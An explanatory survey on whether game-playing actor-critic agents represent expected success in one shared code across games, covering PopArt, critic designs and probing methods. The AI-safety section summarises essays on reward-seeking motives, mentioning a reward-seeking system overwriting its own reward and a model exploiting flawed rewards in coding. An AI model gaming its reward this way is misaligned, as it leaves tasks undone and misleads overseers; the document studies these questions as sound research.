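# Do game-playing agents represent expected success in one shared form across games?

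## Actors, critics and the idea of a shared success signal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward from its environment, and gradually learns to favor actions that bring more reward. Many agents that play video games have an actor-critic design, in which an actor chooses the moves and a critic learns to predict future reward. Every actor-critic agent therefore contains an estimate of its own expected success. It is largely an open question whether an agent that plays many games represents this estimate in one form across all of them or in a separate form for each, and whether the actor uses it.

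### Reward, return and value

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. At each time step t the agent observes a state Sₜ, takes an action Aₜ, and receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ along with the next state. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 a distant reward counts almost in full. An action with a higher immediate reward can therefore have a lower return. Bista gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns a high reward at once, but if the battery is low, the mission fails. Flying off to recharge earns less now but more in total.

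A policy is the agent's rule for acting, usually a probability for each available action in each state. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its current policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Value depends on the player as well as the position. The same screen has a higher value for a skilled agent than for a clumsy one, and its value changes as the agent improves. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and this recursive structure allows value to be learned step by step.

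### One training update

The actor is the part of the agent that outputs the policy. The critic learns to predict value, and training uses its predictions to judge the actor's choices. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted.

In an exercise from Bista's book, the critic predicts a value of 3.0 for the current state. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1.0, and reaches a state that the critic values at 4.0. With γ at 0.9, the revised estimate for the starting state is 1.0 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6. This is 1.6 higher than the prediction, and that difference estimates the advantage. The critic's prediction then moves from 3.0 toward 4.6, and the policy shifts to make the action more likely in similar states, by an amount proportional to 1.6. If the difference had been negative, the action would have become less likely.

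Training therefore reinforces an action only when its return is higher than the critic predicted. In another of Bista's examples, the critic predicts a return of 4.2 from a state, and three actions taken from that state return 6.8, 4.0 and 2.7. Their advantages are +2.6, −0.2 and −1.5, so training makes the first action more likely and the other two less likely, although all three returns were positive.

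The actor's side of this update treats the advantage as a fixed number. The actor doesn't have to compute value itself, and the agent can play without its critic once training ends. Some training methods don't use a critic at all. Bista describes several such methods now used for language models, which sample a group of answers to the same prompt and compare each answer with the group's average. A model trained this way need not contain any value estimate, so the guarantee of a readable success signal is specific to actor-critic agents.

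### Torsos, heads and probes

In a modern agent, the actor and critic are both neural networks. The torso is the stack of layers that turns an observation, such as a screen image, into a list of numbers called features. A head is a final output layer that reads those features. The actor and critic may share a torso, each with its own head, or have separate torsos. Sharing saves computation, but Bista warns that the actor's and critic's training signals can then change the shared features in conflicting ways, because the features that help choose an action differ somewhat from those that help predict a return.

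The value head is often a single linear layer. If h(s) stands for the torso's features in state s, the head computes

V(s) = w · h(s) + b

where w is a list of weights, one per feature, and b is a constant. The weights w define a readout direction: as the features move along it, the predicted value rises.

A linear probe uses the same formula, but a researcher fits its w and b after the network has been trained, without changing the network. The researcher runs the network on many states, records its features, and finds the w and b that best predict a chosen quantity, such as the return that actually followed. If the probe also predicts well on new states, the features encode the quantity in a form that a linear function can extract. A probe can succeed using information that the network never uses, so its success does not show that the information affects the network's behavior.

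### Atari and Procgen

Two collections of games supply most of the evidence. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the older one, a common interface to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and has 18 joystick actions. The reward differs from game to game and is usually the change in score between frames. Scores also run on different scales. One of the paper's learning agents averaged 6,459 points in *H.E.R.O.* and 16 in *Boxing*, a gap that later designers handled with normalized value heads. What counts as doing well differs too. In *Tennis*, the best policy in the paper's comparison was in effect to refuse to play, since an agent that never serves never loses a point.

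Procgen is a set of 16 games in which an algorithm generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few layouts. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) gave all the games the same format, with 64 by 64 pixel color images as input and 15 possible actions. To test generalization, they trained agents on a limited set of levels and measured performance on levels the agents had never seen. Agents overfitted heavily to small sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap in performance between familiar and new levels.

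These experiments hold out levels within a game. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that holding out a whole game is a harder test, because a new game can change the objective and the meaning of the controls as well as the appearance. It also distinguishes agents that use the same training settings for every game from agents that use a single set of weights for all their games. DreamerV3, a learning algorithm, handles more than 150 tasks with one set of training settings, but it trains a separate network for each task. Only agents that share weights across games can use the same features to represent value in two games. For separately trained networks, researchers can only ask whether the internal codes resemble each other after some translation.

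Even an agent that uses the same weights for every game may represent expected success differently from game to game. In a controlled study of 120 training configurations, Luo and colleagues report that skill with the interface transferred broadly, while gains specific to a game world transferred only to closely related worlds. The study measured performance rather than internal representations, but it shows that one network can hold both general and local knowledge.

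### Three grades of the question

The question of a shared success signal comes in three grades, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. Value is decodable within each game: for any given game, some readout recovers the agent's expected return from its features.
2. Value is decodable in the same way across games: one readout direction works in all of them, up to a change of scale and offset.
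3. The policy acts on that common signal: changing it would change what the agent does.

Expected success is easy to decode within a single game because the value head already decodes it, so any critic that has learned something will pass this test. A researcher can conclude from a pass that training worked, but not that an actor with its own torso represents expected success, since no value head reads that torso, nor how the representations in different games are related.

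A shared value code makes a stronger claim. Write g for the game. In a network with a shared code, value in every game has roughly the form

V_g(s) = α_g (w · h(s)) + β_g

with a single w for all games. The positive number α_g allows for the difference between a game that pays in thousands and one that pays in single points, and β_g allows for a different baseline. With separate codes, w itself changes from game to game. The critic's training objective is indifferent between the two arrangements as long as the predictions come out right. A large enough network could represent success in *Boxing* with one group of features and success in *H.E.R.O.* with another, and it would predict just as accurately. The telling experiment would fit a probe on some games and apply it to a game left out of the fitting. No published study appears to have done this, which leaves the case for or against a shared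 code resting on indirect evidence.

Whether the policy uses the success signal is a separate question. An actor may respond directly to enemies, gaps and exits, while the critic separately computes value from the same features. The signal would then correlate closely with the agent's behavior without causing it. To establish that the policy uses the signal, a researcher has to alter the signal and check whether the actions change. The policy and critic can disagree in practice, as they did in an experiment with a wall in CoinRun, one of the Procgen games.

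### Why the question matters for AI safety

People who study the risks of advanced AI want to know what a system will pursue after training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behavior, and that very different patterns can do so equally well. One candidate is a single motive to obtain reward, active in every context. Another is a patchwork of narrower motives, each active in its own contexts, which the essay calls a kludge. Both can earn the maximum reward in training, so researchers cannot tell them apart by training score.

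The essay argues that diverse training environments favor a general motive to score well. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no habit tailored to it. If the agent still knows which actions would score well, a general drive to score well produces those actions and training strengthens that drive, whereas a local habit is strengthened only in the environments where it applies. The essay also gives reasons why a patchwork of narrower motives might develop instead. Developers might use only a few reward functions, so one motive for each would be enough, and habits tied to a context are quicker to execute than reasoning about reward. It mentions an experimental model that cared about exploiting flawed rewards when writing code but behaved well in conversation.

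Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay by the same author, explains why this matters. A system that seeks reward for its own sake would exploit a bug that let it overwrite its reward, even if the task remained undone. The essay also describes a variant that seeks the return on each individual action, which is very nearly what a critic learns to predict. It says that any such motive is far from certain to emerge.

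*Physics of RL* turns the diversity argument into a small mathematical model. It sorts training attempts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward, a fraction p of the total, and those in which it does not. Expected reward in an environment is then

p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

where each skill is the average reward from attempts of that kind. Local skill consists of habits that suit one environment and may carry over poorly to others. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over, provided that there were enough environments, and the rarer it was at the start, the more environments it took. The result depends on two assumptions: reward-seeking must help on average, and it must transfer between environments at least as well as local skill does. The essay has no experimental test of either, and it concedes that some of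 its simplifications are unrealistic, among them that progress in one kind of skill never helps the other.

None of these essays examines the internals of a game-playing critic, so the link to value codes is an inference. If training on many games produced one internal quantity that represented "this is going well" in all of them, a general motive could naturally attach to it. Environment-specific behaviors would look more likely if each game had its own code. Both inferences are loose, because *The behavioral selection model* treats a motivation as a summary of what a system does and doesn't claim that a matching mechanism exists inside it. The argument also assumes that the system can work out what will be rewarded in a new setting, which may be too much to expect of a small network trained on Atari screens.

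In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against expecting trained agents to mainly seek reward. In Turner's view, reward shapes an agent by strengthening the computations that led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin acquires habits of noticing and grabbing trash. Reward does not by itself make the agent think about reward, just as training in a blue room does not by itself make it want blue walls. Selecting agents for high reward also does not show that they want reward, because the process selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal. Turner's argument covers methods that adjust a policy directly, including Proximal Policy Optimization, which Cobbe and colleagues used to train most of their Procgen agents. Whether it applies to other methods is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*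 reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Turner concedes that in a broad curriculum, many different tasks may all reinforce reward-based thinking, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only in its own narrow setting. This applies directly to agents that play many games. Turner also describes how a prediction could become a motive. An internal signal that eating pizza will be rewarded could become connected to the movements of eating it, though Turner treats this as one of several possible outcomes. In a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be a connection from the value signal to the choice of action. A critic could predict returns perfectly in every game and still lack that connection.

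## What the design of a multi-game critic guarantees

A critic's architecture guarantees, before any experiment, that a probe can read the agent's value estimate from the last layer of features. In an agent that plays many games, the architecture also determines whether all games must share one readout direction or each can have its own.

### Why value is readable from the last layer

*Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) describes the standard layout for Atari agents, in which the actor and critic share a torso and a single linear layer on top of it produces each output. The value head and a linear probe on the last features h(s) therefore have the same form, w · h(s) + b. Copying the value head's w and b into the probe reproduces the critic's output on every state with zero error, so a probe fitted to that output by least squares must also reach zero error on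 the states used to fit it. With enough varied states in the fit, the probe also matches the critic on new states. The fitted weights may still differ from w. For example, if two features always rise and fall together, the probe can divide the weight between them differently and give the same predictions.

The proof doesn't depend on training, so a critic with random weights passes the same test, although its output predicts nothing. To find out whether a critic has learned anything, a researcher has to compare its output with the returns that followed.

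A critic's estimate can differ from a state's true value even after long training. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two environments share one state and the critic can't tell which environment it is in. Under the best action, the state is worth 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one. The critic's estimate approaches the average, 0.6. A probe would recover 0.6 perfectly, although it is the wrong value in both environments.

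The guarantee also applies only to the features that feed the critic's final linear layer. In earlier layers, value may depend on combinations of features that no linear function can extract. The guarantee covers the actor's features only if the actor and critic share a torso.

Some recent critics don't have a linear value head at all. *Stop Regressing*, a 2024 paper on training value functions by classification, describes a network that assigns probabilities to a row of possible values z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. The prediction is their average, weighted by probability:

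V(s) = p₁(s)z₁ + p₂(s)z₂ + p₃(s)z₃ + …

A nonlinear function called the softmax turns the head's raw scores into these probabilities. A linear probe on the last features may therefore only approximate the critic's estimate, though the estimate is still easy to obtain by running the head.

### One critic with 57 heads

The multi-task PopArt agent of 2018 is an early example of a critic with a separate value head for each game. It built on *IMPALA* (2018), which trained one network on 57 Atari games at once, with 200 million frames per game. IMPALA's median human-normalized score was 59.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%.

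*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) argued that differences in the scale of returns limit the performance of agents trained on several games at once. In actor-critic training, the size of an update grows with the size of the return, so games with large or frequent rewards have the most influence on the shared weights. Clipping individual rewards doesn't remove the imbalance, because some games still give rewards more often than others. The imbalance also shifts during training, because the agent improves faster at some games.

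Their solution was to give each game its own value head and its own normalization. For game i, the critic first computes a normalized value and then converts it to the game's own scale:

nᵢ(s) = wᵢ · h(s) + bᵢ

Vᵢ(s) = σᵢ nᵢ(s) + μᵢ

Written for all the games together, this is

**V**(s) = **σ** ⊙ (W h(s) + **b**) + **μ**

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. W has one row for each of the 57 games, and in the Atari agent h(s) has 256 features.

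The numbers μᵢ and σᵢ track the mean and standard deviation of the returns in game i. After each batch of play, the algorithm moves μᵢ slightly toward the latest returns:

μᵢ ← (1 − β)μᵢ + βG

It keeps a similar running average νᵢ of the squared returns and computes σᵢ as √(νᵢ − μᵢ²). The step size β was 0.0003. In training with unclipped rewards, μᵢ rose above 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* and never went above 15 in *Bowling*.

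When a batch comes from game i, the algorithm computes the normalized return (G − μᵢ)/σᵢ and subtracts the prediction nᵢ(s). It uses this difference to update head i and the torso beneath it, and a matching difference as the advantage for the policy update. The batch does not update the other 56 heads, but batches from every game update the torso and the policy.

A change in μᵢ or σᵢ would by itself alter all of the critic's predictions for game i. The algorithm prevents this by adjusting the head at the same moment. If the statistics change to μᵢ′ and σᵢ′, the new weights are

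wᵢ′ = (σᵢ/σᵢ′) wᵢ

bᵢ′ = (σᵢbᵢ + μᵢ − μᵢ′)/σᵢ′

Substitution shows that the prediction stays the same:

σᵢ′(wᵢ′ · h(s) + bᵢ′) + μᵢ′ = σᵢ(wᵢ · h(s) + bᵢ) + μᵢ

Suppose wᵢ · h(s) is 2, bᵢ is 0, σᵢ is 10 and μᵢ is 50, so the predicted value is 10 × 2 + 50 = 70. If σᵢ rises to 20 and μᵢ to 60, the adjusted head gives wᵢ′ · h(s) = 1 and bᵢ′ = −0.5. The prediction is still 20 × (1 − 0.5) + 60 = 70.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) and proved that it preserves outputs for any input. PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Their proof also covers a full matrix of scales, which could mix several outputs. The multi-task agent uses only one scale per game, so its rescaling never mixes the heads.

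### Why the 57 directions need not agree

Rescaling multiplies wᵢ by the positive number σᵢ/σᵢ′. This changes the length of wᵢ but not its direction, so the angle between any two heads stays the same. Only gradient updates can change a head's direction, and those for wᵢ come only from game i. No term in the training objective compares wᵢ with another game's head.

The shared value code defined earlier allows each game its own scale and offset but requires a common direction w. PopArt supplies the scale and offset explicitly, as σᵢ and μᵢ, but does not constrain the direction. If training made all 57 rows of W point the same way, the agent would have a shared code at its last layer. The design also allows 57 directions at right angles to one another, since a space of 256 features can hold up to 256 of them.

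The heads all read the same features, so the torso might save capacity by computing one general feature for "going well" that every head uses. That would result from training, not from the design. Hessel and colleagues reported scores and normalization statistics but not the angles between heads, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### What the policy receives

The PopArt agent's policy never receives the index of the game, because Hessel and colleagues wanted a single general policy that could play without it. The agent therefore has to infer the game from the screen. The critic uses the index only during training, to select the right head.

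This agent uses the value estimate only to make the policy updates less noisy. Subtracting the estimate from the return leaves the average policy update unchanged, because the estimate doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. During play, the policy head turns the features into action probabilities without using the value heads.

The policy head reads the same 256 features as the value heads, so it can use information about value, but the design doesn't determine whether it does.

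### The scores

Hessel and colleagues trained agents both with the original rewards and with clipped rewards, where every reward above 1 becomes 1 and every reward below −1 becomes −1. The median human-normalized scores across the 57 games were:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without reward clipping, the original agent learned almost nothing in at least half of the games. With PopArt, the agent performed almost as well without clipping as with it. Hessel and colleagues believed theirs was the first single agent to exceed median human performance on the full set of games. These results come from episodes that began with a random number of idle moves. When episodes started from positions taken from human play, the PopArt agent scored 101.5% with clipping and 93.7% without.

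The improvement came from the normalization rather than the extra heads, since a version with 57 heads and no normalization did slightly worse than the original agent. The scores therefore show that one set of weights can play many games well when each game has a similar influence on training, but they are not evidence for or against a common value direction.

In *V-MPO*, Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) kept one normalized value output per game, changed how the policy was updated, and reported higher multi-task Atari scores. Their actor and critic also shared most of their parameters.

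### Three ways to build the critic

A critic for many games can have one common output, one head per game, or one output with a task embedding, and each design fixes different things in advance.

| Design | The same in every game | Can differ between games | What a new game needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common output | Torso and readout direction | Nothing except the input | Nothing; the existing output applies |
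| One head per game | Torso | Readout direction, scale and offset | A new head |
| One output plus a task embedding | All network weights, including the final readout | The embedding, and through it the features | A new embedding |

*IMPALA* used one common output for all games and did not give the network the game's identity. If the output is linear, a single w decodes the critic's estimate in every game, so the design guarantees the second grade of the question, decodability in the same way across games, at the last layer. This may reveal little about how the agent represents success, because the torso could evaluate *Boxing* and *H.E.R.O.* by entirely separate routes and combine the results only in the final features. Finding a common direction in an earlier layer would be more informative, because the design doesn't impose one there.

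A common output also has to take a single value when the input doesn't reveal the environment. Liu and colleagues show that under the usual squared-error training, the best single value is the average of the environments' values, weighted by each environment's probability given the input. This explains the 0.6 in their small example. A network can usually tell Atari games apart by how they look, so this averaging is a bigger problem among similar-looking levels of one game.

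Separate heads avoid the conflict. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries*, a 2026 paper on a drone that learns four maneuvers, uses them on the grounds that the maneuvers have different reward structures and a single head would be prone to conflating them. *VaDar* (2026), a method for agents with several subgoals, has an optional critic of the same type, with one output per subgoal. Its outputs share a torso so that features learned for one subgoal are available to the rest. Neither avoiding conflation nor sharing features requires the heads to point in the same direction.

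A task embedding is an extra input that identifies the task to the network. *TD-MPC2* (2023) uses one for robot control, and *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one to both the policy and the critic. Its actor can therefore use the task's identity from the start, unlike the PopArt actor. According to *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), the design is appealing because it allows some specialization while most parameters remain shared, and because a new task needs only a new embedding.

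How much freedom an embedding gives depends on where it enters. Suppose that a linear head read the features h(s) and the embedding e_g of game g side by side. It would compute

V_g(s) = w · h(s) + u · e_g + b

where u holds the weights on the embedding. The embedding could then only raise or lower all the values in a game by a constant, and every game would have the same readout direction on h(s). If nonlinear layers follow the embedding, it can also change which features count toward value. A feature that raises the estimate in one game might then have no effect in another.

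*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) uses this second arrangement. In its Atari agent, an image encoder processes the screen alone, and later layers combine the encoder's output with the game's embedding. Nauman and colleagues point out that with separate heads, each task's value must be a linear function of the shared features, whereas embeddings remove this restriction. This makes the internal code harder to predict from the design. The final weights are the same for all games, but the features they act on already depend on the game. The critic also predicts value by classification, so even the single-game guarantee for linear probes does not strictly apply.

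### Why value is not a probability of success

Value equals the probability of winning if a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Few of the games here are like that, and the meaning of a value depends on how each game awards points and how training handles them.

Reward scale is the most obvious difference. A predicted return of 15 would be high for the *Bowling* agent described above and negligible in *Crazy Climber*. The meaning of zero also varies, since it is the best possible value in a game where the agent can only lose points and the worst in one where it can only gain them.

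Clipping brings the scales closer together but changes what the value measures. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that it makes an agent maximize how often it is rewarded rather than how much. Clipping has no effect in *Pong*, where every reward is already between −1 and 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost can be worth as much as 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but both count as 1 after clipping. The agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts, while an agent trained with PopArt on the original rewards hunted them.

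Reward clipping is also hard to avoid without some other normalization. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of the 57 games, typical gradient sizes varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude with unclipped rewards. No single step size suits all the games when gradients vary that much. The range was almost four orders of magnitude with clipping, and less than two with PopArt and no clipping.

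Learning from the original rewards doesn't always lead to better play. In *Time Pilot*, the PopArt agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the discount factor γ of 0.99, which they say made both agents optimize only for rewards within about a dozen seconds.

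That horizon is short in Atari games, which run at 60 frames per second. An agent that repeats each action for four frames makes 15 decisions per second, so a reward 12 seconds away is 180 decisions away, and discounting reduces it to 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%, of its size. A reward one minute away keeps about 0.01%. If no points are scored in between, a position from which the agent is certain to win in a minute can therefore have almost the same value as one from which it is certain to lose. Even in the simple game where a win gives a reward of 1, a certain win 100 decisions away has a value of 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of winning immediately.

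Episode length matters as well. If a game pays a steady reward of r per decision for T more decisions, the value is

r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this approaches 100r as T grows. A high value in such a game mostly means that the agent is likely to survive for a while, whereas in a game with a single reward at the end, it means that the end is near and likely to be good. Hessel and colleagues, following common practice, also ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, so in games with lives their critic predicted the points before the next lost life rather than the final score.

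PopArt's normalized value is easier to compare between games. When nᵢ(s) equals 1, the critic predicts a return one standard deviation above the agent's recent average in that game. Even an agent that plays badly reaches states where the predicted return is well above its own average, so a high nᵢ(s) doesn't mean the agent plays well by human standards. If the 57 heads shared a direction, the common signal would be closer to "better than usual for this agent in this game" than to "likely to win".

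The offset matters less than the rest. Höftmann and colleagues show that raising every value in a game by the same constant, with a matching adjustment to the rewards, leaves all advantages unchanged. They trained a critic to predict only the difference in value between two states:

V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ) = w · (h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ))

The constant b drops out, so this critic never learns an absolute level. Agents trained with it outscored those with an ordinary critic in 30 of 49 Atari games. This supports defining a shared value code so that each game can have its own offset.

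Other critics use different units. Nauman and colleagues divide the rewards in each task by the largest return the agent has achieved there so far, which makes value roughly a fraction of the agent's best result. *TD-MPC2* predicts value on a logarithmic scale because rewards differ so much between tasks. A logarithm is nonlinear, so two games could share a readout direction in log units but not in raw points. Researchers comparing games therefore have to choose the units before fitting a probe.

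## How to tell one shared value code from many separate ones

A single probe can predict value well in two games even if the agent encodes value separately in each. A probe can also score very badly in a second game when the agent uses the same code in both. The result depends on how a researcher fits and scores the probe. Two invented games are enough to show this.

### A worked example in two games

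Suppose an agent plays games A and B with one torso. Two of its features, x and y, vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

In the simplest arrangement, x encodes value in both games, and only the scale and offset differ:

V_A = 10x + 5

V_B = 0.1x

A linear probe fitted in game A learns 10x + 5. In game B its predictions rise and fall exactly with the true value, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Another common measure, R², gives a very different picture. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so perfect predictions score 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. The error in game B is 9.9x + 5, which has a mean square of 98.01 + 25 = 123.01, while the variance of V_B is only 0.01:

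R² = 1 − 123.01/0.01 = −12,300

The probe's direction is right, so the researcher keeps it and refits only the scale and offset on states from game B. Multiplying the prediction by 0.01 and subtracting 0.05 gives 0.1x, and R² rises to 1.

Now suppose value is x in game A and y in game B, and both features vary in both games. The probe from game A reads x, which is unrelated to value in game B, so its correlation with value there is 0, and rescaling can't change that. If a single probe is fitted on equal amounts of data from both games, the best linear fit is (x + y)/2. This has a correlation of 0.71 with value in each game, even though the games share no value code.

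The result is even more misleading if each feature is always zero in the other game. This could easily happen in a network, for example if a feature responds only to an object that appears in one game. A probe fitted on both games then learns x + y, which equals x in game A and y in game B. One set of weights predicts value perfectly in both games, even though there is no shared code. A probe fitted on game A alone gives the same output for every state of game B, because the data don't determine the weight on y and the usual penalty on large weights sets it to zero.

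| How the agent encodes value | Fitted on A, tested on B | Fitted on both, tested in each |
|---|---|---|
| x in both games | Correlation 1 | Correlation 1 |
| x in A, y in B, both active | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.71 |
| x in A, y in B, each silent in the other game | Constant output, predicts nothing | Correlation 1 |

The pooled probe, in the last column, gives the same result for a fully shared code as for two codes that never overlap. Any analysis that pools games before looking for a value signal has this weakness. One example is the mapping of internal states in agents trained in XLand, a large family of generated 3D games.

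A critic with one output for all games can mislead in the same way, since it could learn to output x + y. Comparing the weights of separate heads doesn't help either. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so if y is silent in game A, training on A never changes the weight on y in A's head. The two heads could therefore have identical weights while relying on different features. They could also share a code despite having perpendicular weights, if the torso contained two copies of one signal and each head used a different copy.

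### The held-out-game test

A more informative test is to fit the probe on some games and apply it to another. Neuroscientists have a standard version of this test. According to *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, a variable is in an abstract format if a linear decoder can generalize to task conditions it wasn't trained on. Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker test because the decoder trains on trials from every condition, so only the test trials are new.

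For a game-playing agent, the researcher would train one network on all the games, freeze it, and record its features in each game along with the returns that followed. They would normalize the returns within each game, then fit a direction w that predicts them from the features, using all the games but one. In the left-out game, they would use a few episodes to set the scale and offset and the other episodes to score the predictions. They would repeat this with each game left out in turn. Each game is left out only when fitting w. The agent must still have trained on it, since otherwise it may have no sensible estimate of value there.

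Returns are partly random, so no probe can predict them perfectly. The transferred probe's score should therefore be compared with a ceiling, which is the score of a probe fitted and tested within the left-out game. If the within-game probe reaches a correlation of 0.6 and the transferred probe reaches 0.55, almost all of the linearly readable value information carries over.

A probe trained on one game can also transfer partially to another. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and value is exactly linear in them, the transferred probe's correlation with value equals the cosine of the angle between the two games' value directions, so directions 60 degrees apart give a correlation of 0.5. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* studies such partly aligned codes in the brain by training a decoder to separate high from low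 value for options on the left and testing it on options on the right.

The refitted scale also has to be positive, because a value direction that reversed between games would still relate them but would not be a common signal of success. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* found such a reversal in how the brain represents position. It trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen, then applied it to activity related to two prey on the same screen. For the prey the person had chosen to pursue, the classifier scored 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5. For the other prey it scored 0.32, well below chance, which means that the same axis carried the information in reverse.

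The hippocampus study also points out that two codes can be linear transformations of each other without sharing a decoder. In the worked example, swapping x and y turns game A's code into game B's. A researcher who fitted such a transformation before comparing the games would find a perfect match between two separate codes.

Passing this test is stronger evidence for a shared code than failing it is against one. A probe fitted on only a few games may fail because it relies on features that happen to correlate with value in those games, even if a shared signal is also present. Fitting on more games makes this less likely. A pass is also stronger evidence in earlier layers, or in an actor with its own torso, because the critic's design doesn't guarantee a pass there.

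### The common-currency hypothesis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists studied a similar question about the brain before multi-game agents existed. The common-currency hypothesis holds that people can choose between an ice cream cone and a magazine because the brain represents the value of both on one scale. Brain-imaging studies found that overlapping regions respond to the value of different kinds of items. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* explains that this overlap is consistent with a common code but can't prove one. It says that later studies provided stronger evidence by using the activity patterns that tracked value in one category to predict value in another.

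Even those studies may have decoded salience (how strongly something attracts attention) instead of value, because they used only rewards. A large reward is both more valuable and more salient than a small one. A large expected loss separates the two, since it is highly salient but has a low value. The same problem could arise in games where the agent can only gain points. *Pong* is a useful control because the agent can also lose points. A salience signal would be high before either player scored, while a value signal would be high only before the agent scored.

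A common value code in one part of the brain doesn't imply one everywhere. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* found value signals in two medial prefrontal areas, but a decoder trained on one task could predict value in another only in the dorsomedial area. A network could likewise have separate codes in some layers and a common one in others.

### Confounds and controls

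Time left in the episode is probably the most serious confound. A feature that tracks it could pass the held-out-game test in games that give a steady reward, where value mostly reflects survival. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A linear probe recovered the fraction of time remaining with an R² of 0.95. When they changed the object named in the instruction, so that the recorded movements no longer served the stated goal, the probe's output barely changed. It apparently tracked how the scene looked, regardless of the robot's assigned task.

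One control is to compare states with the same amount of time left. This can remove real differences in expected success, because success in a survival game means lasting longer. Games with fixed-length episodes avoid this problem.

The screen also displays clues to value, such as the score and the number of lives. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) found that a linear probe on the raw pixels of *Breakout* recovers the score with an R² of 0.9998. A researcher can predict value from the score and lives alone, then check how much adding the agent's features improves the prediction. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) provides labels for quantities such as the score, clock and lives, read from the console's memory.

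Computing one score across pooled games inflates a probe's results, because the probe can score well by identifying the game. Suppose returns average 0 in one game and 10 in another, with a variance of 1 within each. The total variance is 26, of which 25 comes from the difference between the games. A probe that only identified the game would reach an R² of 0.96 without distinguishing good positions from bad ones within either game. Normalizing returns and scoring each game separately removes this effect.

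A flexible probe may also learn a pattern that the network doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels, which it can only fit through its own capacity. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

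Neighboring frames in a game are nearly identical, so a probe can look accurate if frames from one episode appear in both the training and test sets. Each episode should therefore go entirely into one set or the other. To make its random labels, *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps the label sequences of whole trajectories, which preserves the order of labels within each sequence.

An untrained network is another necessary baseline. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, features from an image network with random weights were a strong baseline for reading the state of a game. Accuracy alone may not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang found that one layer of the language model ELMo labeled parts of speech about as accurately as a random representation, but with much higher selectivity.

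The baseline has to be sound. Zhang's probes on a random network scored around −1.2, far worse than guessing the average, and those trained on shuffled labels scored around −0.5. A well-regularized probe with nothing to learn should score close to 0, so these scores suggest overfitting, which may exaggerate the trained networks' advantage.

For agents that start from a pretrained model, the right comparison is often that model before it learned to act. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) found that progress was easier to read with probes from a robot policy than from vision-language models not trained on robot actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the signal in both the robot policy and the model it was built on, but robot training made it considerably clearer.

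### Decoding does not show use

Because a probe can read information that the network ignores, testing for use takes an intervention. A researcher can shift the activations along the probe's direction during a run:

h′ = h + (δ/‖w‖²) w

This raises the probe's reading by exactly δ. If later computations use the signal, the output should change as it would if the quantity itself had changed.

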